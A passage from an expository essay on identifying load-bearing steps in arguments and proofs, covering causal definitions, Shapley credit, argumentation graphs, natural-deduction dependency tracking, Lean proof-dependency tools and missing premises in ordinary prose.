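The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl define a cause partly by what actually happened. They describe a situation with a list of variables, and each variable has an equation that determines its value from the values of others. Outside circumstances set the starting values. To work out what would have happened if a variable had taken a different value, they replace its equation with that value and solve the remaining equations.

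Halpern and Pearl published their definition in 2001 and revised it in 2005. In its latest form, from Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

- AC1: X = x and the outcome both actually hold.
- AC2: there is a set of variables W (possibly empty) and another value x′ such that changing X to x′, while holding W at its actual values, prevents the outcome.
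- AC3: X is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it satisfies AC1 and AC2.

X may consist of several variables, and each of them is then "part of a cause".

The earlier versions have a looser AC2. They allow W to take values w that it did not actually have, as long as changing X to x′ then prevents the outcome. They also require that the outcome still occurs when X has its actual value x and W is set to w, even if any of the remaining variables are held at their actual values. The 2005 version also requires this when only some of the variables in W are set to w.

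To apply this to the bit-count argument, we give each step a variable that is 1 if the step is on the page and 0 if not. The outcome is that the page contains a complete route to "nineteen". Under the 2001 and 2005 versions, step 3 is a cause because, if we cross out step 4, the page has a complete route with step 3 but not without it. By the same reasoning, each of steps 1 to 5 is a cause and step 6 is not. NESS gives the same result. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) gives conditions under which a version of NESS is equivalent to the Halpern-Pearl definition, and every example that Halpern and Pearl had considered meets them.

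The 2015 version gives a different result. Step 4 is on the page, so we may not cross it out to test step 3, and no single step is a cause. Crossing out one step from each route does remove the answer, so each of the six such pairs (1 and 4, 1 and 5, 2 and 4, and so on) is a cause. Steps 1 to 5 are all parts of causes, but step 6 is not. This may be the most useful result of any test so far for a critic, because the pairs are the smallest sets of steps that the critic must refute. The 2015 version also distinguishes steps that are needed together, each of which is a cause by itself, from steps that back each other up.

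Now suppose one route pre-empts the other. A student converts 66666 to decimal, compares it with the powers of two and writes "nineteen". If she hadn't converted it, she would have counted digits and reached nineteen that way. Halpern handles such cases (his example is two children throwing rocks at one bottle) by adding variables for which cause actually produced the outcome. Here one variable records whether the size route produced her answer, and another records whether the digit route did, which can happen only if the size route did not.

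The digit route did not produce an answer. If we hold that variable at its actual value and remove the conversion, she has no answer, so the conversion is a cause. Her ability to count digits is not a cause, or even part of one, because the size route gives the answer whether or not she has it. This result depends on an equation under which the digit route would have taken over. The recorded solution from the first section looks similar, since the model derived nineteen from the decimal figure long before it explained the leading zero, but the text of a solution does not supply that equation.

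Each version of the definition has counterexamples. Suppose step 3 is missing, so the digit route is unfinished and the answer depends on size alone. The 2001 version still counts step 1 as a cause, because it allows us to add step 3 and remove step 4. The 2005 version blocks this but still has a counterexample. If a bodyguard puts an antidote in coffee that nobody has poisoned, the antidote counts as a cause of the drinker's survival, because it would have mattered if there had been poison. By the same logic, a reply to an objection that nobody raised would be load-bearing. In the 2015 version, the antidote is only part of a cause, and the absence of poison is the other part.

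All three versions fail on a variant in which an assassin adds the poison *because* the bodyguard has added the antidote. If we hold the poison fixed, the antidote saves the drinker, so it counts as a cause of survival, even though there would have been no danger without it. Similarly, some remarks in an argument answer an objection that only came up because of them.

The choice of variables also affects what counts as a cause. In Halpern's example, lightning and a match are each enough to start a forest fire, and his definition treats them as two parts of one cause. They become two separate causes if the model adds variables for whether lightning, the match or both started the fire. Halpern considers this desirable, since someone who includes the mechanism presumably cares about it. He also says he knows of no convincing way to show that a definition of cause is right, only that it is useful.

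### Sharing the credit

A yes-or-no answer doesn't indicate how much each step contributes. The usual way to divide credit among contributors comes from the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 proposed a rule for dividing what a group of players earns together. Let v(S) be the worth of a set S of steps, and let n be the number of steps. The Shapley value of step i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

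summed over every set S that does not contain i. The second bracket is what step i adds to S. The first is the probability that exactly the steps in S come before i if someone adds all the steps in random order. So the Shapley value is the average amount a step adds on arrival.

For the bit-count argument, let a set of steps have value 1 if it contains a complete route and 0 otherwise. A step's value is then the probability that adding it completes the first route. Step 6 never completes the first route, so its value is 0 and we can ignore it in the ordering.

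Step 4 completes the first route if step 5 is already there and the digit route is not yet complete. Step 4 comes after step 5 in half of all orders, but in a fifth of all orders it comes last, when the digit route is already complete. Its value is therefore 1/2 − 1/5 = 3/10, and step 5 has the same value. Step 1 comes after both steps 2 and 3 in a third of all orders and comes last in a fifth, so its value is 1/3 − 1/5 = 2/15. Steps 2 and 3 have the same value as step 1. The five values add up to 1.

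The size route therefore gets 0.6 of the credit and the digit route 0.4, although either is enough. The number of steps depends partly on the writer, which weakens the defence one could offer that a route with fewer steps has fewer places to go wrong. If the writer splits the decimal conversion into two sentences, both of them needed, each route has three steps and every step gets 1/6. The digit-counting steps then get more credit than before, although they haven't changed. Bienvenu and colleagues make a similar complaint about databases, where seemingly unrelated facts can affect how two facts compare.

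Bienvenu and colleagues propose a different family of scores. A fact receives a weight for each minimal support that contains it, depending on the size of that support, and its score is the sum of these weights. If the weight is one divided by the number of steps in the support, each digit-counting step scores 1/3 and each step of the size route scores 1/2. Steps in the shorter route still score higher, but only because fewer of them share the same total, and splitting a step in one route no longer affects scores in the other. They prove that every score in the family is a Shapley value for some way of assigning worth to sets. With these weights, a set's worth is the number of complete routes it contains.

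Shapley's rule is the only one that satisfies four conditions: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable players get equal shares, players who never add anything get nothing, and a player's share in two games added together is the sum of their shares in each. But Bienvenu and colleagues find that only two of these conditions are clearly desirable when translated to database queries, and that one makes no sense there. *Tractable Responsibility Measures for Ontology-Mediated Query Answering* (2025) adds that the all-or-nothing Shapley value and the newer scores can satisfy the same list of reasonable properties and still disagree. So these properties do not settle whether the shorter route deserves more credit. Equal credit for each route seems easier to defend, unless there is reason to think the shorter route's steps are more reliable.

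Shapley values also don't show whether a critic needs to refute both of two steps or only one. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), which looks for the steps behind the failures of language-model agents, recommends Shapley values for failures that two steps cause only jointly, and reports that they split the responsibility 0.5 to 0.5. Two steps that are each sufficient alone would also get 0.5 each, but a critic would have to refute both of them, whereas refuting either one is enough when the steps work only jointly. Pre-emption is also a problem, because if the worth of a set depends only on whether it contains a complete route, the digit route keeps its 0.4 even for the student who never used it.

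Computing the values exactly is also infeasible for long texts. A solution of 144 sentences, the average in *Thought Anchors*, has more than 10⁴³ subsets. In *SalaMAnder*, Xin, Shen and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by sampling subsets of each size. They scored the mathematical expressions in worked examples given to language models, and argued that such expressions rarely duplicate one another much. That may be true of short examples, but a solution that includes a check of its answer contains deliberate duplication.

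### Reasons that add up

Many arguments have no complete routes, only reasons that make the conclusion more or less credible. The Shapley formula still applies if the worth of a set is how much it raises the conclusion's probability. In the swimming argument, both signs together raise the probability by 0.753, so each gets half, or 0.376. Removing one sign lowers the probability by only 0.261, because the other partly makes up for it. The two removal scores therefore add up to 0.521, which leaves out about 0.23 of the rise.

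Reasons can also count against a conclusion, or against each other. Researchers in formal argumentation represent this with a quantitative bipolar argumentation graph. Each argument has an initial strength between 0 and 1, and arrows show which arguments attack or support others. A rule then computes each argument's final strength from its initial strength and the final strengths of its attackers and supporters. *Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Graphs* (Kampik, Potyka and colleagues, 2024) compares ways of measuring how much one argument contributes to another's final strength, using five such rules and graphs without loops.

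One of their small graphs has one attack and one support. Suppose the conclusion is that a man has been swimming. The claim that he stood under a garden hose attacks that conclusion, and the claim that the lawn is soaked supports the claim about the hose. All three claims have an initial strength of 0.5.

Under a rule called DF-QuAD, a lone supporter of strength s closes a fraction s of the gap between an argument's initial strength and 1. A lone attacker of strength s removes a fraction s of the initial strength. The soaked lawn raises the hose claim from 0.5 to 0.75. The hose claim then removes three quarters of the conclusion's strength, which falls from 0.5 to 0.125, a change of −0.375.

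The removal function measures how much the conclusion's strength changes when an argument is deleted. Without the hose claim, the strength returns from 0.125 to 0.5, so the hose contributes −0.375. Without the lawn claim, it rises to 0.25, so the lawn contributes −0.125. The Shapley function averages an argument's effect over the combinations of other arguments that could be present: the hose lowers the conclusion's strength by 0.375 with the lawn and by 0.25 without it, while the lawn lowers it by 0.125 with the hose and has no effect without it. The gradient function measures how fast the conclusion's strength changes as an argument's initial strength rises slightly.

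| Function | Hose | Soaked lawn | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | −0.375 | −0.125 | −0.5 |
| Shapley | −0.3125 | −0.0625 | −0.375 |
| Gradient | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.5 |

Only the Shapley contributions add up to the actual change. Removal counts the lawn's effect twice, once by itself and once as part of the hose claim's effect. Kampik and colleagues also study a version of removal that first cuts off an argument's own supporters and attackers, which gives the hose claim −0.25. They then check each function against a list of principles.

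| Principle | Removal | Shapley | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| An argument with no path to the conclusion contributes nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| If the conclusion's strength changed, some argument has a non-zero contribution | Under two of the five rules | Yes | Under two of the five rules |
| The contributions add up to the change | No | Yes | No |
| The sign matches the effect of removing the argument | Yes | No | No |
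| The sign matches the effect of slightly strengthening the argument | No | No | Yes |

Redundant support causes the failures in the second row. Suppose two attackers, each of strength 1, attack a conclusion of initial strength 0.5. Under DF-QuAD, either attacker alone reduces the conclusion's strength to 0. Removing or slightly weakening just one therefore changes nothing, so the removal and gradient functions both assign each attacker a contribution of 0. The Shapley function assigns each −0.25. One could also remove both attackers together. *Set Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation and their Principles* (2025) finds that functions for sets of arguments often satisfy the second row's principle where their single-argument versions violate it.

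No function can satisfy both of the last two rows in every graph. Suppose a conclusion of initial strength 0.5 has one supporter and two attackers, and all three get their strength entirely from the same witness. DF-QuAD multiplies together (1 − strength) for the attackers and subtracts the same product for the supporters. A negative result lowers the conclusion by that fraction of its initial strength. With the witness at 0.6, the result is 0.16 − 0.4 = −0.24, and the conclusion falls to 0.38. Removing the witness would return it to 0.5, so the witness counts against the conclusion by the removal principle. But raising the witness from 0.6 to 0.7 raises the conclusion to 0.395, so the witness counts in favour by the gradient principle. A critic who may get the testimony thrown out should use the removal principle, while the gradient principle suits an investigator who expects to become slightly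 more confident in the witness.

The gap between removal and Shapley scores widens as a conclusion gains supporters. Kampik and colleagues take a conclusion with an initial strength of 0.5 and add supporters of strength 1, using a rule that sums their strengths. With ten supporters, the conclusion's strength reaches 0.995. Removing any one of them lowers it by about 0.001, whereas the Shapley function gives each a score of about 0.05. They think the near-zero removal scores can mislead, because each supporter still accounts for a tenth of the rise. But 0.001 is the right figure for a critic who can refute only one of the ten.

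## Dependency in a formal proof

Deletion, negation and Shapley values all compare an argument with altered versions of it. In a formal proof, every line cites the lines it came from, so a reader can trace dependencies more directly by following the citations back from the conclusion.

Gerhard Gentzen and Stanisław Jaśkowski independently published the first systems of natural deduction in 1934. In these systems a reasoner can assume something for the sake of argument, see what follows, and then drop the assumption, so the reasoner needs a way to tell which assumptions each line still depends on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Deduction Systems in Logic* (2021) traces a convenient method to a 1957 textbook by Patrick Suppes, and E. J. Lemmon used a version of it in a 1965 textbook. Each line has a label listing the numbers of the assumptions it depends on. An assumption's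 label is its own number. A line that follows directly from earlier lines takes all the numbers in their labels. When the reasoner drops an assumption, the label of the resulting line omits that assumption's number.

Here is a six-line proof in Lemmon's style:

| Rests on | Line | Statement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | If today is Monday, the museum is closed | Assumption |
| 2 | 2 | If the museum is closed, its café is closed | Assumption |
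| 3 | 3 | Today is Monday | Assumption |
| 4 | 4 | The café has a new chef | Assumption |
| 1, 3 | 5 | The museum is closed | Lines 1 and 3 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 6 | The café is closed | Lines 2 and 5 |

The label on line 6 does not include 4, so line 6 does not depend on the premise about the chef. If the reasoner drops the assumption that today is Monday, the result is "if today is Monday, the café is closed", which depends only on lines 1 and 2.

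The left-hand column lists only assumptions, so line 5 never appears there, even though line 6 is derived from it. To find the intermediate conclusions that line 6 depends on, a reader has to follow the citations in the right-hand column, from line 6 back to lines 2 and 5, and from line 5 back to lines 1 and 3. These citations, drawn as arrows from each line to the lines derived from it, form the proof's dependency graph.

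### Premises that only look used

Someone who wants the chef to count can add two lines.

| Rests on | Line | Statement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 7 | The café is closed and has a new chef | Lines 4 and 6 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 8 | The café is closed | Line 7 |

Line 8 is the same statement as line 6, but its label now includes the assumption about the chef. Both new lines follow the standard rules for "and". The longer label is still correct in ordinary logic, because a label guarantees only that the listed assumptions are enough to prove the line, and adding another doesn't change that. But we can't use the label on line 8 to determine which assumptions were needed to prove it.

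The American logicians Alan Anderson and Nuel Belnap wanted labels that could serve as such evidence. They were founders of relevance logic, which rejects implications whose two halves are unrelated. Classical logic can prove, for example, that if the café has a new chef, then if today is Monday, today is Monday. The reasoner assumes that the café has a new chef, assumes that today is Monday, repeats the second assumption, and then drops both in turn. In *Routes to relevance*, Standefer (2024) quotes their complaint that it is "crashingly obvious" that such a proof does not derive its result *from* the first assumption.

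Their remedy is the Use Criterion, which requires a proof to actually use its premises to reach its conclusion. A reasoner who has derived B while assuming A may conclude "if A, then B" only if A's number is in B's label. In the example, "if today is Monday, today is Monday" has an empty label, so the reasoner cannot add the assumption about the chef to it as an "if" clause. The same restriction blocks a proof of "if A, then if B, then A".

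The conjoining trick would allow all of this again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relevance Logic* explains that Anderson and Belnap blocked it by letting a reasoner join two statements with "and" only if their labels are identical. Line 7 breaks this rule, because line 6 rests on lines 1, 2 and 3 while line 4 rests on itself. The rule has a serious drawback, because someone who separately assumes that the museum is closed and that the library is closed can no longer infer that both are.

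Standefer also reports a circularity objection from Jack Copeland and Robert Meyer, that the criterion excludes nothing until somebody defines "use". A loose definition gives back classical logic, while a definition stricter than Anderson and Belnap's, one that forbids using the same assumption twice, gives a weaker logic than theirs. Standefer concedes the point. A label can show which premises a proof used, but only under rules that already define what counts as using a premise.

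Another remedy keeps the classical rules and simplifies the proof afterwards. Lines 7 and 8 form a detour, since they introduce an "and" only to eliminate it. Gentzen saw that a series of small rewrites can remove all such detours, leaving a proof in normal form, in which no statement is both the result of an introduction rule and the main input to the matching elimination rule. Dag Prawitz published a proof of this in 1965. Gentzen had written a very similar one in 1933, which Jan von Plato discovered and published in 2008. Normalising the café proof deletes lines 7 and 8, which removes the premise about the chef from the label.

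At least in intuitionistic logic, where the result is cleanest, every formula in a normal proof is also part of the conclusion or of an assumption still in force, so the proof introduces nothing unrelated to the problem.

But a normal proof can still use more than it needs. Suppose we add the premise "if today is Monday, the café is closed". The original six lines are still in normal form and still depend on 1, 2 and 3, although the new premise and line 3 would be enough to prove the conclusion.

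### One derivation and every derivation

"The conclusion depends on this premise" can therefore mean that a particular proof uses the premise, or that every possible proof does. A label shows only whether a particular proof uses it. Deleting the premise tests whether every proof uses it, because every proof does exactly when the conclusion does not follow from the other premises. In the enlarged café argument, every proof uses "today is Monday", but only some use the rule about the museum.

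Whether a premise belongs to a minimal support, the criterion from the previous section, is a better test than whether *some* proof uses it. The conjoining trick makes the second true of every premise, including the one about the chef. The enlarged argument has two minimal supports, lines 1 to 3 and line 3 with the new premise, and neither includes the premise about the chef.

### Finding minimal supports by deletion

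Computer scientists have studied this problem in terms of minimal unsatisfiable cores. A set of formulas is unsatisfiable if they cannot all be true together, and a minimal unsatisfiable core is an unsatisfiable subset that becomes satisfiable if any member is removed. Premises entail a conclusion exactly when adding the conclusion's denial makes them unsatisfiable. If the premises are consistent, each minimal core of the combined set therefore consists of the denial and one minimal support.

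Axiom pinpointing is the same task for ontologies, which are large collections of definitions and general statements that a computer can reason with. It finds the minimal sets of axioms that entail an unwanted result. For example, if a medical ontology implies that finger amputation is a kind of hand amputation, its editors can use pinpointing to find the few axioms responsible, out of perhaps hundreds of thousands.

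The simplest algorithm goes through the premises once, removing each in turn and putting it back if the remaining premises no longer entail the conclusion. The final set is minimal because each premise in it was indispensable when the algorithm tested it, and the set has only shrunk since then.

Unlike the deletion test in the earlier sections, the algorithm permanently removes each premise it finds dispensable before testing the next. In Goddu's example of ten thousand ravens, it discards the first report and keeps the other 9,999, whereas the earlier test found every report dispensable.

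For the bit-count argument, let a set of steps be sufficient if it contains a complete route to "nineteen". If the algorithm tests the steps in order from 1 to 6, it discards steps 1, 2 and 3 because steps 4 and 5 still give the answer. It then has to keep steps 4 and 5, and it discards step 6, which leaves {4, 5}. In reverse order, it discards steps 6, 5 and 4 and ends with {1, 2, 3}. A single pass finds one minimal support, and which one it finds depends on the order of the steps.

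To find every support, the algorithm removes a step from each one it has found and searches again. After finding {4, 5}, it finds {1, 2, 3} whether it starts over without step 4 or without step 5. It then removes one step from each of the two supports. There are six such pairs of steps, and removing any of them leaves steps that give no answer, so the search is complete. These six pairs are also the causes under Halpern's 2015 definition.

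Such a search can take a very long time. If a proof needs twenty premises and each has one interchangeable alternative, there are 2²⁰ (1,048,576) minimal supports. Each check is also a reasoning problem, and no algorithm can settle every such problem in first-order logic (the standard logic of "all" and "some").

The result also depends on which facts the checker can use without proof. A checker with built-in arithmetic would discard all six steps of the bit-count argument, since "nineteen" follows from arithmetic alone. The calculation above avoided this by counting only routes written on the page.

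### Records for changing one's mind

A reasoner who keeps such records can also use them to revise beliefs. In 1979 Jon Doyle described a truth maintenance system, a program that stores each belief with its justifications and marks it "in" or "out". In the bit-count argument, "nineteen" would have two justifications, one from step 3 and one from step 5. If the decimal conversion in step 4 is wrong, the program marks step 4 "out", along with step 5, which depends on it. Step 3 is still "in", so "nineteen" stays "in" and nobody has to repeat the digit count.

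Doyle's justifications can also require that something is *not* believed. A visitor might believe that the museum is open because it is Tuesday and there is no reason to think it is a public holiday. If the visitor learns that it is a holiday, they stop believing the museum is open, even though they still believe it is Tuesday. Lemmon's labels cannot record this kind of reason.

When two beliefs conflict, Doyle's program traces their justifications back to the underlying assumptions and drops one of those assumptions. A program with records of the justifications in the recorded bit-count solution could have traced the conflict between twenty and nineteen directly to the assumption that leading zeros count.

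Doyle's system keeps one consistent set of beliefs at a time. Johan de Kleer's assumption-based version, published in 1986, instead gives each statement a label listing every minimal set of assumptions from which the program has derived it. If we treat the six steps as assumptions, the label on "nineteen" is {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5}. To withdraw step 4, the program ignores the sets that contain it. It also records which combinations of assumptions have led to a contradiction, and removes any set that contains such a combination.

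The conjoining trick does not change de Kleer's labels. Line 8 of the café proof would add the set {1, 2, 3, 4} to the label on "the café is closed", but that label already contains {1, 2, 3}, so the program discards the larger set. It can do this only because someone recorded line 6. Neither system searches for derivations it has not been given. De Kleer's labels can also grow as fast as the number of minimal supports.

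### Lemmas that nobody needs

A lemma is an intermediate result proved for use in a larger proof. Gentzen's sequent calculus represents this use with the cut rule. Under this rule, if A follows from the premises, and C follows from the premises together with A, then C follows from the premises alone. Gentzen proved that every first-order proof that uses cuts can be converted into one without them. The conclusion therefore remains provable without the lemma, so a deletion test that checks only whether the conclusion is still provable gives no weight to any lemma.

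Lemmas can make a proof much shorter. Suppose that 1 has some property D, and that whenever a number has D, the next number has it too. We can show that 1,025 has D by applying the second premise 1,024 times. Or we can first apply it twice to prove that for every x, if x has D, then so does x + 2. Applying this lemma twice proves a second lemma, for x + 4, and so on up to the tenth, for x + 1,024. This proof takes 21 applications, two to prove each lemma and one to apply the tenth lemma to 1.

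Deleting any one of the ten lemmas adds nothing to that total. Without the lemma for x + 32, for instance, the reasoner proves the lemma for x + 64 by applying the one for x + 16 four times. This takes two more applications than before, but the reasoner saves the two that proving the missing lemma would have taken. Deleting all ten raises the total from 21 to 1,024. Testing the lemmas one at a time therefore makes each look useless, because the remaining lemmas can make up for the missing one.

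Removing lemmas can lengthen a proof much more than this. In 1979 Richard Statman and V. P. Orevkov independently described sequences of first-order theorems that have short proofs with lemmas. Without lemmas, the shortest proofs grow like a tower of twos (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on) that gets taller with each theorem. This growth eventually exceeds any formula with a fixed number of stacked exponents. A tower of three twos is 16, a tower of four is 65,536, and a tower of five has 19,729 digits.

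The best-known single example is in George Boolos's 1987 article "A Curious Inference". Ketland (2025), in *Boolos's Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL*, sets it out. It has the same two premises about D and three more that define a function f on the positive integers:

- f(n, 1) = 2
- f(1, x + 1) = f(1, x) + 2
- f(n + 1, x + 1) = f(n, f(n + 1, x))

The conclusion is that f(5, 5) has D. Here f(1, x) is 2x, f(2, x) is 2 to the power x, f(3, x) is a tower of x twos, and f(4, 4) is a tower of 65,536 twos. The conclusion is obviously true, because D holds of 1, and if it holds of a number, it holds of the next. But a first-order proof, roughly speaking, has to get to f(5, 5) one number at a time. Boolos showed that in a standard textbook system any such proof has at least f(4, 4) symbols, which is more than any physical device could write down.

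Yet there is a proof of a page or two in second-order logic, which can also generalise about properties. A set is inductive if it contains 1 and, for every number in it, the next number. N is the set of things that belong to every inductive set. The main lemma is that if x and y are in N, so is f(x, y). Since 5 is in N, so is f(5, 5). The things with property D form an inductive set, so f(5, 5) has D. Ketland divides the argument into fourteen lemmas, and the proof-checking program Isabelle verifies each one quickly.

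This saving is not an instance of Statman and Orevkov's result, which concerns lemmas within first-order logic. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) points out that allowing cuts would not help the first-order proof, because it needs a formula that quantifies over properties, which first-order logic cannot express. Boolos's example also relies on a stronger kind of helper, the notion of an inductive set. This notion appears in neither the premises nor the conclusion and adds no new assumption about D or f, but without it nobody could finish the proof.

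In *Who Finds the Short Proof?*, Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2022) tested how much of the short proof automated provers could find. The provers could not solve the problem unaided. When the researchers supplied two definitions, one of "inductive" and one built on it, several provers found the lemmas and completed the proof. A single definition combining the two also worked, and was faster. The hard part for these programs was finding the definition.

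A reasoner with limited time can thus need a lemma even when the conclusion is provable without it. We can say that a group of lemmas is needed at budget B if the conclusion has a proof of at most B steps with them but none without them. In the doubling example, the ten lemmas are needed as a group at a budget of a hundred applications, though no single one is. At a budget of two thousand, the conclusion can be proved without any of them.

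### What Lean reports

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written by people and AI systems in its own formal language. A single command lists the axioms a theorem's proof relies on, including those inherited from library results. *AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that runs this kind of check on a large scale. The service accepts only three axioms, which come with Lean's standard library. One treats equivalent propositions as equal, another governs how objects are grouped into equivalence classes, and the third is a form of the axiom of choice. The service also rejects any proof that contains "sorry", a placeholder that lets an author skip a step and still compile the file.

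Like Lemmon's labels, the list of axioms describes one proof. If the list includes the axiom of choice, then this proof uses it somewhere, perhaps deep in a library lemma, but another proof of the same theorem might not.

AXLE reports a theorem's dependencies at three levels: what its statement mentions, what the source code names, and what the fully worked-out proof contains. The last two can differ, so even in a completely formal language, what the author cites is an imperfect guide to what the proof uses. An automatic tactic (a command that builds part of a proof) may find and use a lemma that the source never names, or it may use only some of the lemmas the author lists for it.

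Lean also flags tactics that do nothing. AXLE removes these, along with any "have" step (a fact proved midway) that the rest of the proof never refers to, and repeats this until nothing changes. *AI4SLT* (2026), a project that formalised statistical learning theory in Lean, explains that one round is not enough because deleting an unused fact can leave others unused if only the deleted fact relied on them. Tracing the dependency graph back from the conclusion would find all the unused facts at once.

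A fact introduced through a conjoining trick would remain after such a clean-up, since a later line refers to it. Deleting steps and rechecking the proof is more thorough. *NanoProof* (2026) includes an algorithm that removes a tactic whenever the rest of the proof remains valid without it, then starts again on the shorter proof.

### Shortening machine-written proofs

AI systems trained to produce correct Lean proofs get no reward for brevity, and their proofs are often very long. One system's proof of the first problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) was 4,357 lines long and had sixteen times as many characters as the informal version. In *ProofOptimizer*, Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to shorten such proofs, using Lean to check every attempt.

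They first removed the tactics that Lean flagged as doing nothing, and then had the model rewrite the proofs repeatedly. Their results on two standard collections of problems, miniF2F and PutnamBench, show how differently the two stages performed:

| Average length in tokens | miniF2F | PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original proofs | 334 | 1,468 |
| After removing do-nothing tactics | 302 | 1,359 |
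| After repeated rewriting | 75 | 811 |

The first stage cut the average proof length by about 10% on miniF2F and 7% on PutnamBench. After rewriting, the average reduction per proof was 88% on miniF2F and 57% on PutnamBench, and four IMO proofs shrank by 44% to 54%. The do-nothing tactics were strictly idle, but a rewritten proof may reach the theorem by another route, in which case the old steps were load-bearing in the old proof. The 88% reduction therefore does not show that 88% of a typical miniF2F proof was idle.

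In *Lean Refactor*, Lu, Kong and colleagues (2026) gave a general-purpose language model a library of rewriting strategies and reduced proof length by 88% on miniF2F, 70% on PutnamBench and 79% on proofs of 2025 Putnam competition problems. On proofs from four research projects, the reductions were only 20% to 34%. This may be partly because people took more care to keep those proofs short, and partly because the proofs rely heavily on other results in the same project, which makes them harder to rework.

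A proof might be short only because it relies on a powerful library lemma. Lu and colleagues checked for this and found that the new proofs had fewer dependencies in 42% to 67% of cases, depending on the collection. They take this as evidence of real simplification, and for those proofs it is, but the other 33% to 58% had no fewer dependencies than before.

Deletion alone improves a proof less once a model has worked on it. Milikic, Đurić and Kunčak (2026), in *Verified Proof Refactoring with Codex and Qwen*, had a language model improve sixty proofs and then ran an automatic clean-up that tried deleting local facts, shortening lists of lemmas and making other small simplifications. They kept a change only if Lean still accepted the proof and its score rose. The score averages three percentages: the reduction in length, the reduction in checking work, and the share of required Lean versions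 that accept the proof. The clean-up improved 28 of the sixty proofs but raised the mean score only from 82.07 to 82.18. It also limited the number of deletions it tried, so the final proofs may not be minimal.

Shorter proofs can take longer to check. When Lu and colleagues optimised for length alone, Lean took twice as long on average to check a miniF2F proof as it took for the original, because a few proofs became many times slower. Choosing strategies for speed instead cut the time by 30%. Gu and colleagues found the same problem in proofs where the model had replaced an efficient method with a brute-force check of every case. The theorem could be proved without the longer, efficient method, but Lean checked proofs that used it faster.

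## Finding dependencies in ordinary prose

Unlike a formal proof, ordinary prose rarely states which earlier steps each step depends on, and it usually leaves out some premises. If someone says "Today is Monday, so the museum is closed", the listener has to supply the rule that the museum closes on Mondays. To trace dependencies, an analyst must first decide what is missing and which sentences support which. Either decision can change which steps are identified as load-bearing.

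### Choosing the missing premise

Any argument becomes deductively valid if the analyst adds the statement "if the premises are true, the conclusion is true". Hitchcock (1985), in *Enthymematic Arguments*, calls this the argument's associated conditional. Adding it validates even the step from "two plus two equals four" to "Ulan Bator is the capital of Mongolia".

The added conditional also makes every stated premise load-bearing. Suppose a friend writes, "Today is Monday and the café has a new chef, so the museum is closed." If the analyst adds "if today is Monday and the café has a new chef, the museum is closed", the conclusion depends on both stated premises, so the one about the chef is load-bearing. If the analyst instead adds "the museum closes on Mondays", the premise about the chef is unnecessary, even though the friend's text is the same.

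Scholars of argument have proposed several rules for choosing an argument's missing premise. Hitchcock takes the conditional "if the premises, then the conclusion" and generalises it over whatever expressions occur in it more than once. Under this rule, "Socrates is a man, so Socrates is mortal" assumes that every man is mortal. His reason is that critics often reply with a parallel case. If someone argues that the contraceptive Depo-Provera is safe because it is effective, a critic can answer that the Dalkon Shield was effective but not safe. That answer would be irrelevant if the argument assumed only that if Depo-Provera is effective, it is safe.

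How far to generalise is a matter of judgement. Hitchcock considers the argument that marijuana should be legal because it is no more dangerous than alcohol, which is legal. He generalises it to all substances but not to all activities, since it seems unfair to answer it by comparing hang-gliding with driving without a seat belt. His rule also keeps the chef in the friend's conditional, which becomes "whenever it is Monday and the café has a new chef, the museum is closed" when generalised over days.

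Jacquette, in *Charity and the Reiteration Problem for Enthymemes*, allows the bare conditional but ranks it as the least charitable repair, to be used only when the analyst has independent reasons to reject all the others. That rule would favour "the museum closes on Mondays" and make the statement about the chef idle. Sometimes it is better to repair the conclusion. In Dumas's novel *The Black Tulip*, tulip growers argue that despising flowers offends God, that the offence grows with the flower's beauty, and that the tulip is the most beautiful flower. They conclude that whoever despises tulips offends God "beyond measure". An analyst could add the premise that the tulip's beauty is beyond measure, but Jacquette thinks it is arguably more charitable to weaken the conclusion to "whoever despises tulips offends God as much as anyone can by despising a flower".

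Paglieri and Woods (2010), in *Enthymemes*, give parsimony more weight than charity. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst reject the bare conditional because it adds nothing to what the speaker has already implied, and they normally replace it with a general principle. *Hidden Premises, Hidden Treasures?* (2010) recommends keeping both, with the principle as the ground for the conditional. If Tony says that Max can fly because bats can fly, Bob can reply that Max's wings are torn, which rejects "if Max is a bat, Max can fly" without denying that bats can fly.

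### Data and warrants

Stephen Toulmin's 1958 book *The Uses of Argument* offers a different way to describe what is missing. Toulmin separated an argument's data, the facts the speaker relies on, from its warrant, the rule that lets the speaker draw the conclusion from them. In his best-known example, the datum is that Harry was born in Bermuda, the conclusion is that Harry is presumably a British subject, and the warrant is that people born in Bermuda generally are.

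Hitchcock also prefers to treat the unstated assumption as a rule rather than an omitted premise, partly because people seldom notice leaving a premise out. For example, he had recently concluded that a house would be easy to find because it was just off the main road, and he was not aware of having omitted anything. He therefore distinguishes the argument's assumption, which the conclusion needs, from the arguer's assumption, which the person had in mind. An analyst who finds the argument's assumption still does not know whether the person had it in mind.

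On a dependency graph, a warrant belongs to an arrow rather than a step, so a test that deletes statements one at a time will never delete it, although a critic can still attack it. Yu and Zenker's inconsistency problem involves the choice between treating a link as a rule and treating it as a premise, since the link between wet suits and swimming is an unstated rule in one of their arguments and a premise in the other. *The Problem of Missing Premises* describes a more radical suggestion by Dan Levi, who argued in 1995 that premises seem to be missing only because analysts insist on laying arguments out as premises and conclusions.

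### Steps that answer objections

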